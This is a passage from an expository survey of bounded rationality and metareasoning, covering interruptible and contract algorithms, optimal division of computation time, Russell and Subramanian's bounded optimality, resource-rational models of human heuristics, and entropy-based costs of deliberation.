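The agent therefore needs at most four times as long as it would with advance notice, provided the interruption comes after the first run finishes. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) states the same result in terms of hardware, with a processor four times as fast making up for not knowing the deadline.

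Doubling is the best choice of growth rate. If each run is $b$ times as long as the last, the worst ratio approaches $b^2/(b-1)$, which is 4 when $b$ is 2 and 4.5 when $b$ is either 1.5 or 3. López-Ortiz and colleagues credit Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing with proving in 2003 that no other kind of schedule does better than 4. They also proved the best ratio for an agent with $n$ problems and $m$ processors that does not know which problem it will have to answer:

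$$\frac{n}{m}\left(\frac{m+n}{n}\right)^{(m+n)/m}$$

With two problems and one processor this is 6.75. With one problem and two processors it is about 2.6.

The factor of four applies to time, and quality does not fall in proportion. With the profile above, an agent interrupted just before 15 seconds has an answer of 86% quality, while a single run of that length would have given 99.9%. Earlier interruptions lose more quality. Just before 7 seconds, the agent has only the result of a two-second run, at 63%, while a single run would have reached 97%.

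Predicting the deadline helps only if the prediction is very accurate. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes schedules that cut the factor from 4 to 2 when the predicted interruption time is exactly right. If the prediction is 12 seconds, the agent can fill the first 1.5 seconds with short runs and then do runs of 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds, the last of which ends just in time. If the interruption comes a moment early, however, the 6-second run is useless and the factor is back to 4. The agent could plan to finish its last run slightly early, but it would then give up either the exact factor of 2 or the guarantee of 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that if a prediction gives the correct probability for each possible interruption time, some doubling schedule always brings the factor down to about 2.8 on average.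 *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) adds a method for revising the schedule when a better prediction arrives between runs.

Language models that reason at length before answering are close to interruptible. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped several open-weight models partway through mathematics and programming problems and made them answer. The models' answers were usually more accurate when they had completed more of their reasoning.

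The models did not always stop thinking when they were supposed to, though. After an early interruption on a hard problem, some wrote answers up to ten times as long as usual because they kept reasoning inside the answer. When the researchers forced them to start writing code immediately, they reasoned in the code comments. A profile that plots accuracy against reasoning tokens alone therefore understates how much computation a model uses when it is stopped early. When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once, which Wu and colleagues call panic, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

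### Dividing a fixed budget

Now suppose an agent has 10 seconds for two tasks, one worth 100 and the other worth 25, and that both have the profile $1-e^{-t/2}$. If it spends $a$ seconds on the first task, the total value is

$$100\left(1-e^{-a/2}\right)+25\left(1-e^{-(10-a)/2}\right)$$

If the last moment spent on one task brought more than the last moment spent on the other, the agent could raise the total by moving a little time across. At the best split, no such move helps, so the last moment on each task must bring the same gain:

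$$50e^{-a/2}=12.5e^{-(10-a)/2}$$

The solution is $a=5+\ln 4$. The agent should spend about 6.4 seconds on the first task and 3.6 on the second, for a total value of 116.8. An equal split gives 114.7. Dividing the time in proportion to the value of the tasks, 8 seconds to 2, gives 114.0, which is worse than an equal split because the extra time goes to a task that is already nearly finished.

For any number of tasks with diminishing returns, let $V_i(t_i)$ be the value of task $i$ after $t_i$ seconds. The best division has a single rate $\lambda$ such that

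$$V_i'(t_i)=\lambda \text{ if } t_i>0,\qquad V_i'(0)\le\lambda \text{ if } t_i=0$$

Some tasks may get no time. In the example, if the budget were under 2.8 seconds, the agent should spend all of it on the first task.

The rate $\lambda$ is also the value per second of a little more time, which is about 2 units when the budget is 10 seconds. If saved time were worth 5 units per second, the agent should spend only 4.6 seconds on the first task and 1.8 on the second. The stopping rule thus applies the same principle, counting whatever else the agent could do with the time as one of the competing uses.

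Dean and Boddy turned this into a procedure. The agent divides its time into short slices and gives each slice to the task that is then improving fastest. If the tasks have different deadlines, it should plan the slices backwards from the last deadline. Suppose the task worth 100 is due after 4 seconds and the task worth 25 after 10. The agent first assigns the last 6 seconds to the smaller task, because the larger one is already due by then. It then does best to spend all of the first 4 seconds on the larger task, for a total of 110.2. Planning forwards would give some of those 4 seconds to the smaller task, for a total of 105.7.

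Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derived the rule for memory. Extra memory can make a program faster, but each addition usually saves less time than the one before. When two programs share a fixed amount of memory, their total running time is lowest if a little more memory would save each the same amount of time. Omohundro compared this to a piston between two gases, which settles where the pressures are equal.

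The same argument applies to any resource that a system divides among its parts. Omohundro called the general result the resource balance principle. At the optimum, a little more of the resource would raise expected utility by the same amount whichever part received it. The talk applies the principle to learning time, the precision of calculations, the choice of theorems to prove, and the sizes of an animal's heart and lungs. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that systems able to improve themselves would come to allocate their physical and computational resources by a universal principle.

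Omohundro also used this reasoning to answer the regress problem. Thinking about how to think takes time away from acting, and at some point acting has the higher expected utility. This explains why an ideal agent would stop, but a real agent still has to estimate when.

### Where the rule breaks down

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows its profiles. Suppose a task worth 100 units is equally likely to be easy, with the profile $1-e^{-t}$, or hard, with the profile $1-e^{-t/4}$, and that each second of thinking again reduces the net value by 5. If the agent knew which kind of task it had, it would stop after 3.0 seconds on an easy task and 6.4 on a hard one, for an average net value of 63.9. If it had to use one stopping time for both, it would choose about 4.3 seconds and average 60.8. Finding out which kind of task it has is therefore worth at most about 3 units.

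An agent can often tell whether to keep thinking by checking its progress, but checking also takes time. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) presents a technique for deciding when to check, based on how much the algorithm's performance varies, how well the agent can judge the quality of its current answer, and how long each check takes.

When a performance profile jumps, the stopping rule can stop too early, as myopic metareasoning often does. If an algorithm produces nothing for 10 seconds and then returns an answer worth 100, and each second of computation reduces that value by 5, the rule would make the agent give up immediately, although running the algorithm to the end would leave 50. To avoid this, the agent has to compare the net value of whole runs instead of the gain from the next moment.

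Dividing a budget also becomes harder, as it did for the newspaper company with three cities. Suppose an agent has 10 seconds and three such tasks. One yields 66 after 6 seconds, and the other two yield 50 each after 5. The first has the highest return per second, but choosing it leaves only 4 seconds, too few to finish another task. The agent would get 100 instead of 66 by doing the other two.

When marginal returns increase, the division that equalizes marginal gains can be the worst one. Suppose two tasks share 10 seconds, and each is worth $t^2$ after $t$ seconds. Spending 5 seconds on each equalizes the marginal gains but yields only 50, while spending all 10 on either task yields 100.

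The rule is also hard to apply to tasks that depend on one another. Suppose an agent must find evidence and then draw a conclusion from it, and the result is worth 100 times the quality of the evidence times the quality of the reasoning. Spending $t$ seconds on either task gives it a quality of $1-e^{-t/2}$. With 10 seconds in total, the best plan is to spend 5 on each, which yields 84. But a procedure that gives each slice of time to the task with the highest immediate gain finds no gain at the start, because improving either task alone adds nothing while the other's quality is zero. At the optimum, the last moments spent on each task still bring equal gains, but the agent can't calculate those gains by looking at each task separately.

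Dean and Boddy's analysis assumes that tasks are independent, which they say amounts to assuming that coordinating responses brings no benefit. They left open how to produce a profile for an algorithm that combines several others. By the time of Zilberstein's survey, controlling such systems had become its own field.

### When the task changes during the thinking

An agent may also have to start thinking before it has all the facts. Dean and Boddy considered a robot that takes one set of sensor readings and then works out how to respond to a coming event. The earlier it takes the readings, the more time it has to think, but the further it must extrapolate from them.

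*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) studies the same trade-off for language models that receive their input bit by bit, as in a spoken conversation, and calls it the information–slack dilemma. In one example, four blocks of text arrive a second apart, starting at 0 seconds, and the answer is due at 4.5 seconds. If the agent knows the question from the start, it can count what it needs as each block arrives, doing 1.25 seconds of work in total and answering at 4.25 seconds. If the question arrives only at 4 seconds and the agent starts counting then, it would answer at 5.25 seconds, after the deadline.

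The agent could instead build a general index of the text, which would take 3.25 seconds of work and let it answer any question at 4.25 seconds. Or it could guess the question and start counting. A correct guess takes 1.75 seconds of work and delivers the answer exactly on time, while a wrong one delays it to 5.5 seconds. If guesses are right 60% of the time, the index is the better choice, as long as the agent has enough processing time to build it. With only 2.75 seconds of processing available, guessing becomes the better option. The timings are illustrative, and Zhang offers the framework as a research agenda rather than a tested method.

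Early work can also become worthless, or worse, if the task changes. Suppose a piece of early work costs $c$, brings a gain $g$ if the task stays the same, which has probability $p$, and costs a further $r$ to undo if it does not. It is worth starting only if

$$pg-(1-p)r>c$$

Zhang points out that the work needed to undo an outdated assumption depends on how the agent stores its intermediate results. If the agent records the assumptions behind each conclusion, it can discard only the conclusions that relied on the outdated assumption. If it has already blended the assumption into a summary, it may need to rebuild the summary from the original evidence.

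Wu and colleagues tested how well language models cope with such changes. They altered problems, for example by changing a number, and then corrected the alteration while the model was reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Some models doubted the correction and kept working on the altered version, even though they had been told to expect updates. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that it had verified the update, the problem disappeared on the easier mathematics sets but was only reduced on the harder ones.

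With that sentence added, continuing from the existing reasoning usually took fewer tokens than starting again. On programming problems, one model never needed more than 110% of its usual reasoning, even when the correction came 90% of the way through. Starting over at that point would have brought the total to about 190%.

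## Choosing the best program for a given machine

An agent that decides which computations to run, and for how long, does so by running a program that somebody chose. Russell and Subramanian argue that a theory of rationality should judge this choice, because designers control the program, and the program produces all of the agent's actions and computations. They compare this approach to a shift in ethics, where some philosophers moved from judging single acts to judging general rules for acting.

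### Functions, programs and machines

An agent function gives the agent's action at each moment for every history of percepts it might have received by then. It describes the agent's behaviour but not how the agent produces it. Doing nothing counts as an action, and an agent often does nothing while it is still thinking, so the function also covers when the agent acts.

An architecture is the machine that runs the agent's program. At each time step it takes the latest percept and the program's internal state, carries out a limited number of instructions, and produces an action and a new internal state. Let $M$ be the architecture, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\text{Agent}(l,M)$ the agent function that results from running program $l$ on it. The feasible set contains every agent function the machine can produce:

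$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{\text{Agent}(l,M) : l\in\mathcal{L}_M\}$$

The set of feasible agent functions is much smaller than the set of computable ones, because a feasible function needs a program that gives the right output at the right time, not just eventually. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but on an ordinary computer it would run out of time first, so its agent function there is to make no move at all. On a fast enough machine, the same program would have a different agent function.

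To compare programs, the designer needs a utility function that scores whole histories of the world. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be the environments the agent might face, each with a probability, and let $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ be the average utility that program $l$ achieves in them when it runs on $M$. A program $l_{\text{opt}}$ that the machine can run is bounded-optimal if

$$V(l_{\text{opt}},M,\mathbf{E})\geq V(l,M,\mathbf{E})\quad\text{for every program } l \text{ in } \mathcal{L}_M$$

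Perfect rationality is defined the same way, except that the agent is compared with all agent functions, including those that no program can produce on this machine.

The designer supplies the utility function, and the program need not contain it. A program that never calculates an expected utility, or that only looks up stored answers, is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run does better on average. Whether a program is bounded-optimal also depends on its machine and its environments, so the best program for one computer may be a poor choice for another.

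Judging programs can also change which behaviour counts as rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone. If perfectly rational players play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If this number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a result about bounded optimality that limits memory instead of speed.

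### Three procedures and a deadline

Finding the best program is possible when the machine is simple enough. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine with a set of decision procedures. Each procedure takes a known time to run and recommends an action of known expected quality. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has finished.

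In their example, the first procedure has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and the machine receives a signal when it arrives. If the program runs all three in order, the first finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7, while the third would finish at 14, which is always too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, when the machine has an answer worth 0.2, and after 7 seconds three-tenths of the time, when it has one worth 0.5. The program's value is

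$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$$

Running only the second procedure is also worth 0.25, because it finishes before the deadline half the time. No other list does better. Running the first procedure before the second gives the machine an answer worth 0.2 from 2 to 5 seconds, when it would otherwise have none. But from 5 to 7 seconds, the machine has an answer worth 0.2 instead of 0.5. The gain of 0.2 over three seconds equals the loss of 0.3 over two seconds, so the value stays at 0.25. If the first procedure took only 1 second, running it before the second would raise the value to 0.30.

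The best program is different if the deadline is known, or if there is no deadline but each second that passes lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount. The table compares several programs in these cases.

| Program | Deadline uniform over 0–10 s | Deadline known to be 7 s | No deadline, cost of 0.05 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First procedure | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second procedure | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
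| Third procedure | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| First, then second | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that running a single procedure is optimal in both cases. With a known deadline, the best choice is the procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. When the value of an answer falls by a fixed amount $c$ per second, the best choice is the procedure with the highest $q-ct$, where $q$ is its quality and $t$ its run time. Running other procedures first would only use up time, since the machine acts on the best answer it has.

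When the deadline is uncertain, running a sequence of procedures can be better than running any single one, because the early procedures provide a result to use if the later ones don't finish. There is always an optimal sequence in which both quality and run time rise from each procedure to the next. This still leaves $2^n$ possible sequences for $n$ procedures, or about a trillion for 40. Instead of checking them all, the designer can find the best sequence that ends with each procedure at each possible time, building longer sequences from shorter ones. This takes on the order of $n^2L$ steps, where $L$ is the total run time of all the procedures. For 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million. For some kinds of deadline, the number of steps depends only on $n$. It grows as $n^3$ at most when the deadline is uniformly distributed, and as $n^2$ when it is exponentially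 distributed, which means the chance that it arrives in the next second is the same however long the machine has waited.

These results require the signal. Without it, the agent risks missing the deadline whenever it keeps thinking, just as a researcher who keeps improving a paper risks a rival publishing first. Russell and Subramanian leave that case open.

### A simulated mail sorter

The method was applied to a simulated machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has to finish sorting each letter before the next one arrives, and letters arrive at irregular intervals. A letter sent to the right bin scores 1 and one sent to the wrong bin scores 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time.

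The machine had 40 neural networks to choose from, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network that runs for $t$ seconds reads the code correctly with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$. This is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 93% after three. They compared four kinds of program:

- the bounded-optimal sequence of networks
- the best single network
- the network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, which they call the 50% rule
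- a network that finishes before the next letter 90% of the time

Each program could fall back on the reject bin if no network had finished.

The bounded-optimal sequence and the best single network each earned the most per second when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more than the single network on the same hardware. The 90% rule did poorly when letters arrived every three seconds or faster, but matched the best single network when they arrived more slowly. The 50% rule matched the best single network only at the fastest rates and did far worse when the average gap was more than five seconds.

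Running a short network and then a longer one can score higher than running any single network, because the short one rarely fails to finish and the longer one improves on its answer when there is time. If the deadline were simpler, with the next letter equally likely to arrive at any time from 0 to 10 seconds and rejected letters scoring nothing, the best single network would be the two-second one, averaging 0.67 per letter. Running the one-second network and then the three-second one would average 0.74.

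In another test, the gaps between letters became more variable while their average stayed at 20 seconds. The sequence's performance hardly changed, but its lead over the best single network grew. Russell and Subramanian conclude that an agent facing unpredictable demands should probably have several default responses, from crude to sophisticated. The size of the gain depends on the accuracy curve they assumed, and they did not test a real sorting machine.

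### Allowing a constant factor

Exact bounded optimality is a demanding standard because a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when they compare algorithms by how their running time grows with input size. To sort a million items, a method that needs $n\log_2 n$ steps takes about 20 million steps, while one that needs $n^2$ takes a trillion. That difference matters on any computer, whereas making each step slightly faster is not considered a real advance.

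Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a version of the machine that is $k$ times as fast. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

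$$V^*(l,kM,n)\geq V^*(l',M,n)$$

In other words, the program would be at least as good as any rival in all sufficiently complex environments if its machine were faster by some fixed factor. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control how long they run. A similar definition covers memory.

If a faster machine is allowed, a designer can build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The program runs a series of smaller programs, each designed for a known deadline twice as long as the one before. The same doubling schedule makes contract algorithms interruptible. If each smaller program is optimal for its deadline, the full program needs a machine only four times as fast to match the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines. In the mail-sorting simulation, such a program on a machine four times as fast sorted more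 letters, and more accurately, than the best program for each arrival rate on the original machine.

The combined program still needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a signal at the deadline, the program stops then. If each second of computation reduces utility by a fixed amount, the designer calculates a target quality, and the program stops once it reaches that target. This is satisficing, with the target as the aspiration level.

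The slack also makes it easier to build large systems from parts. A designer who can divide a known amount of time among the components can use the same doubling construction to handle unknown deadlines. Russell and Subramanian cite a result by Zilberstein and Russell that the work of dividing the time grows linearly with the size of the system when the components form a tree with limited branching.

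The looser standard hides differences that matter in practice. A fast enough machine would make up the 7% that separates the best single network from the best sequence, so both can count as asymptotically optimal. The definition also places no limit on $k$, so a program that needs a machine a million times as fast still qualifies, even though it would be impractical.

### Human heuristics as programs

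Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain why people think as they do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat the brain as the machine and look for the heuristic, or rule of thumb, that makes the best use of it. If $H$ is the set of heuristics a brain can carry out, the resource-rational heuristic for a situation is

$$h^*=\operatorname{argmax}_{h\in H}\left(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\right)$$

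Here $u$ is the utility of the resulting decision or judgment. The cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort.

A researcher using this method first states the problem that a mental ability solves. The researcher then lists the basic operations the mind might use and the resources each requires, and derives the heuristic that makes the best use of those operations. After that, the researcher compares the heuristic's predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the predictions are wrong.

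People who estimate a number by adjusting a first guess tend to end up too close to the guess, a bias called anchoring. *Beyond bounded rationality* (Lieder, 2018) argues that this bias, which psychologists took as a sign that people think too little, can be a rational use of limited time. If each adjustment takes time, the best point to stop can come before the estimate has moved far enough.

The method has also produced a heuristic previously unknown to researchers. In the experiments, people chose among bets on, for example, the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew how likely each colour was, but had to click to see what each bet would pay for each colour. A computer program derived the best heuristic for cases in which the stakes are low and one colour is much more likely than the others. A person using it checks only the payoffs for the most likely colour and takes the first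 bet that pays enough. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a follow-up experiment used this heuristic in the kind of problem for which it is best.

In research on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but their steps matched those of the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Many of their departures from that strategy must therefore have worsened the trade-off only slightly. Lieder found that people choosing among bets were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be.

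People gather too little information for some decisions and too much for others. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) found that people choosing among bets generally used their limited resources well but gathered too little information. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much in simple perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right.

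As expected, people also use simpler strategies under time pressure. In an experiment with 99 people, *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found that hurried participants repeated earlier choices more often and paid less attention to expected rewards. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* found that people relied mainly on one feature when they had little time and combined several when they had more. These results show that people economise on thinking, but not that they do so optimally.

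Resource rationality has since returned to AI. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent proposals for aligning AI with human interests use resource rationality because people have limited cognitive abilities and their preferences may be inconsistent.

### Who finds the program?

One objection to bounded optimality is that it moves the hard problem of working out how to think from the agent to the designer, who has to find the best program among an enormous number of candidates. Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution and learning have usually found a good heuristic before a person needs it, so people don't have to solve the optimisation problem themselves.

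Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that the search for a resource-rational design is NP-hard. In their version of the problem, evolution must find a way of choosing actions that does well enough on average across a given set of situations without exceeding a limit on the resources it uses. Settling for a good design instead of the best one does not avoid the difficulty in general, because the proof also covers standards below the optimum. Random variation and selection do not avoid it either, since the limits on efficient computation are thought to apply to random searches too.

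By the same analysis, evolution or a designer could easily find a perfect maximiser, because a short program can try every action in every situation the agent might be in and pick the best. But that program would take far too long to run.

The objection is correct that the difficulty remains, but moving it to the designer can still be worthwhile, as it is when a designer works out metareasoning in advance. The designer of a mail sorter has to find a good sequence of networks only once, and a machine that handles six letters a minute can then use it to sort over three million letters a year. NP-hardness also applies only to the worst case, and Russell and Subramanian's methods find the best sequence quickly for several common kinds of deadline. Rich and colleagues suspect that the real world is "friendly" in some way that makes good designs easier to find, though they say this is not yet an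 explanation.

The designer also needs to know which environments the agent will face and how likely each is. *Embodied Heuristics* objects that optimisation under constraints is not what Simon meant by bounded rationality, because he wanted to study how people decide when they lack this kind of knowledge. Lieder and Griffiths try to allow for such ignorance by averaging a heuristic's performance over all the environments that fit the available information. This helps if the true environment is among those considered, but the designer still has to specify the possible environments and how much weight to give each.

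Bounded optimality is therefore more useful for comparing programs than for finding them. A designer can run two programs on the same machine, in the same environments, and see which does better without knowing what the best possible program is.

### Choosing the costs afterwards

Another objection is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing their assumptions about the effort of deciding after they see the behaviour. A researcher can say that someone who buys the first car they see finds comparing cars very tiring, and that someone who spends a year comparing cars finds it easy.

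The three procedures show when this objection applies. Each has a quality equal to a tenth of its run time in seconds, so with a fixed penalty per second, the third procedure is best if the penalty is below 0.1, and running nothing is best if it is above 0.1. Suppose an agent always runs the second procedure. That choice is optimal only if the penalty is exactly 0.1, and then it ties with the others. The claim that the agent is optimal under a fixed penalty per second is therefore easy to test. But if the researcher can change the kind of penalty, it is easy to make the behaviour count as optimal, for example by assuming a deadline of six seconds.

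Lieder and Griffiths accept that revising a model's assumed computational limits to fit the data can produce bad models of behaviour that is simply irrational. They recommend measuring limits such as memory capacity and processing speed independently or, when that isn't possible, judging a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not designed to fit. The heuristic for choosing among bets is a good example, because it was derived before the follow-up experiment. They also concede that such limits are still difficult to measure, which can make these models hard to refute in practice.

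Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, emphasises that a way of proceeding is the best an agent can do only relative to the agent's limits and a standard for doing well. The utilities that set this standard may be the agent's own or come from an engineer or from evolution. Calling an agent resource-rational is therefore informative only if the goals and limits are also stated.

The objection is weaker for machines than for people, because an engineer can measure a processor's speed and memory and can set the penalty for delay before testing the program. The objection still applies if a developer sets that penalty only after seeing how long the system tends to compute.

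### Training as a search for a program

Training a neural network looks much like a search for a bounded-optimal program. The network's layout and hardware are the architecture, and its numerical weights are the program. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's average score on a large set of examples. A network of a given size does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each output, so training can only find programs that work within that limit.

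How closely training resembles a search for the bounded-optimal program depends partly on what training rewards. A language model trained to predict text learns a good program for predicting text, which may not be the best program for booking flights. If a later stage rewards only correct answers, it doesn't penalize longer reasoning. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 units, and another thousand tokens would raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 91% but use computation worth 2 units. The extra reasoning would add only 1 unit of expected value, so a bounded-optimal program would skip it, but training that rewarded only accuracy would favour it. To search for the bounded-optimal program, training has to deduct from the reward what the computation will be worth when the model is in use.

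Training may also stop far from the best program. The usual method makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to improve the score slightly, but it is not generally guaranteed to find the best weights. Rich and colleagues' result suggests that no efficient method could guarantee this for every possible set of tasks. Even a program that is best on average over the training examples can do badly if the agent's real tasks are different.

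Russell and Subramanian show what a guarantee would look like for their simple machine. A learning algorithm finds one procedure for each possible run time and estimates its quality, and the designer then uses these estimates to choose the best sequence. Suppose each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth. The finished program then satisfies

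$$V(l_{\text{opt}})-V(l)\leq\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$$

If the procedures are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates within 0.01 of the truth, the program is at most 0.04 worse than the bounded-optimal one. The error in the estimates counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one. This bound holds with high probability if the learning algorithm can reliably come close to the best procedure of each length. Earlier work had proved that this is possible for only some kinds of procedure.

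In this result, the learning algorithm is outside the agent, and the tasks stay the same while it learns. An agent that learns as it works may change the tasks it meets later. Russell and Subramanian add that if such an agent's program is too small, it may have no stable best configuration. It would then have to plan for a shorter period and keep rewriting itself as its program went out of date.

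## Measuring limited rationality in bits of information

To find a bounded-optimal program, a designer has to know the machine in detail, including how long each procedure takes. A more abstract model omits the machine and needs only a description of what the agent would do without thinking, and one number that sets how far thinking can shift its behavior from that starting point. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives this model from a few assumptions about cost.

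The agent starts with a default distribution $p_0$, the probability that it would choose each option without deliberating. The default may be a habit, a rough first guess or an equal chance for every option. Deliberation changes it into a new distribution $p$, and the agent incurs a larger penalty the further $p$ is from $p_0$.

### The price of leaving the default

The model measures this distance by relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

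$$D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The result is in bits. If the default gives eight options equal chances, narrowing them to four takes one bit, and settling on one takes three.

An agent can also shift its probabilities without ruling anything out. Icard explains how to measure this shift in bits by imagining that someone reports each choice in a code of zeros and ones. A code designed for eight equally likely options uses three digits for each. Suppose the agent picks one option half the time, two others an eighth of the time each, three a sixteenth each and two a thirty-second each. A code with shorter strings for the more common options would average about 2.3 digits per choice. The difference, about 0.7 bits, is the relative entropy.

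The logarithm follows from Ortega and Braun's assumptions. The resources needed to reach an outcome depend only on its probability, less probable outcomes need more, and the resources used in successive stages add up. Going from eight options to four and then from four to one must therefore take the same resources as going from eight to one directly, and only a logarithm has this property.

### The best affordable choice

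The agent chooses $p$ to maximise its expected utility minus the cost of leaving the default:

$$\sum_x p(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive number, and $1/\beta$ is the price of information in units of utility. The natural logarithm measures information in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. The solution multiplies each option's default probability by $e^{\beta U}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

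$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for $U(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is the relative entropy between $p$ and $p^*$, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the agent does best with $p^*$.

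When $\beta$ is close to zero, the penalty on information is very large and the agent keeps to its default. As $\beta$ grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best option. Physicists use the same formula for a system at a fixed temperature, so $\beta$ is often called the inverse temperature. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) notes that economists borrow only the mathematical form and do not suppose that the agent has a literal temperature.

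### Large errors disappear first

Suppose three options are worth 10, 8 and 0, and the default gives them equal chances.

| β | Chance of choosing 10 | Chance of choosing 8 | Chance of choosing 0 | Expected utility | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 16.8% | 7.57 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 9.42 | 0.70 |
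| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | under 0.01% | 9.76 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.01% | 9.96 | 1.46 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the agent almost never chooses the worthless option but still takes the second-best more than a quarter of the time. Always choosing the best option would use 1.58 bits, or 1.10 nats, and each nat subtracts 2 units from the net result. That would leave 7.8, compared with 8.4 for the distribution in the table.

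An agent with limited resources can avoid most large errors while still making small ones. Raising $\beta$ by 0.5 divides the odds of choosing the worthless option over the best one by 148, but divides the odds of choosing the second-best over the best by only 2.7. The probability of choosing the second-best option rises at first, to about 38%, because the agent shifts probability from the worthless option to both of the others. In general, if all options have the same default probability, an option that falls short of the best by $g$ contributes to the expected loss in proportion to $g\,e^{-\beta g}$, which is greatest when $g=1/\beta$. Much larger errors contribute little because they are rare, and much smaller ones because they lose little.

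The agent also chooses more carefully when the stakes are higher. With $\beta=0.05$, it gets an average utility of only 6.9 from these three options. If they were worth 100, 80 and 0 instead, it would choose with the probabilities in the table's row for $\beta=0.5$, because the probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the utilities.

This pattern depends on the agent's default, however. If the agent by default chooses the worthless option 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it will still choose the worthless one about a third of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

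The model can also limit the total number of bits instead of penalizing each one. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) lets the agent's strategy diverge from its prior strategy by only a set number of bits. If the three options are equally likely by default and the limit is one bit, the agent's highest possible expected utility is 9.72, the same as with $\beta$ at about 0.91. The first bit adds 3.72 to expected utility, and the remaining 0.58 bits needed for a perfect choice add only 0.28.

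### Paying attention

Economists use nearly the same mathematics to describe people who do not take in all the facts available to them. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) studied agents whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel with limited capacity, measured in bits. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) explains that in this theory, attention rather than access to data limits a manager. Of all the signals that carry no more than a given amount of information, the manager gets the one most useful for the decision.

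The cost is now the relative entropy between the agent's choice probabilities in a given situation and its average choice probabilities, averaged over the situations it might face. According to *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the default in such problems is the agent's average behaviour, which must be worked out as part of the solution.

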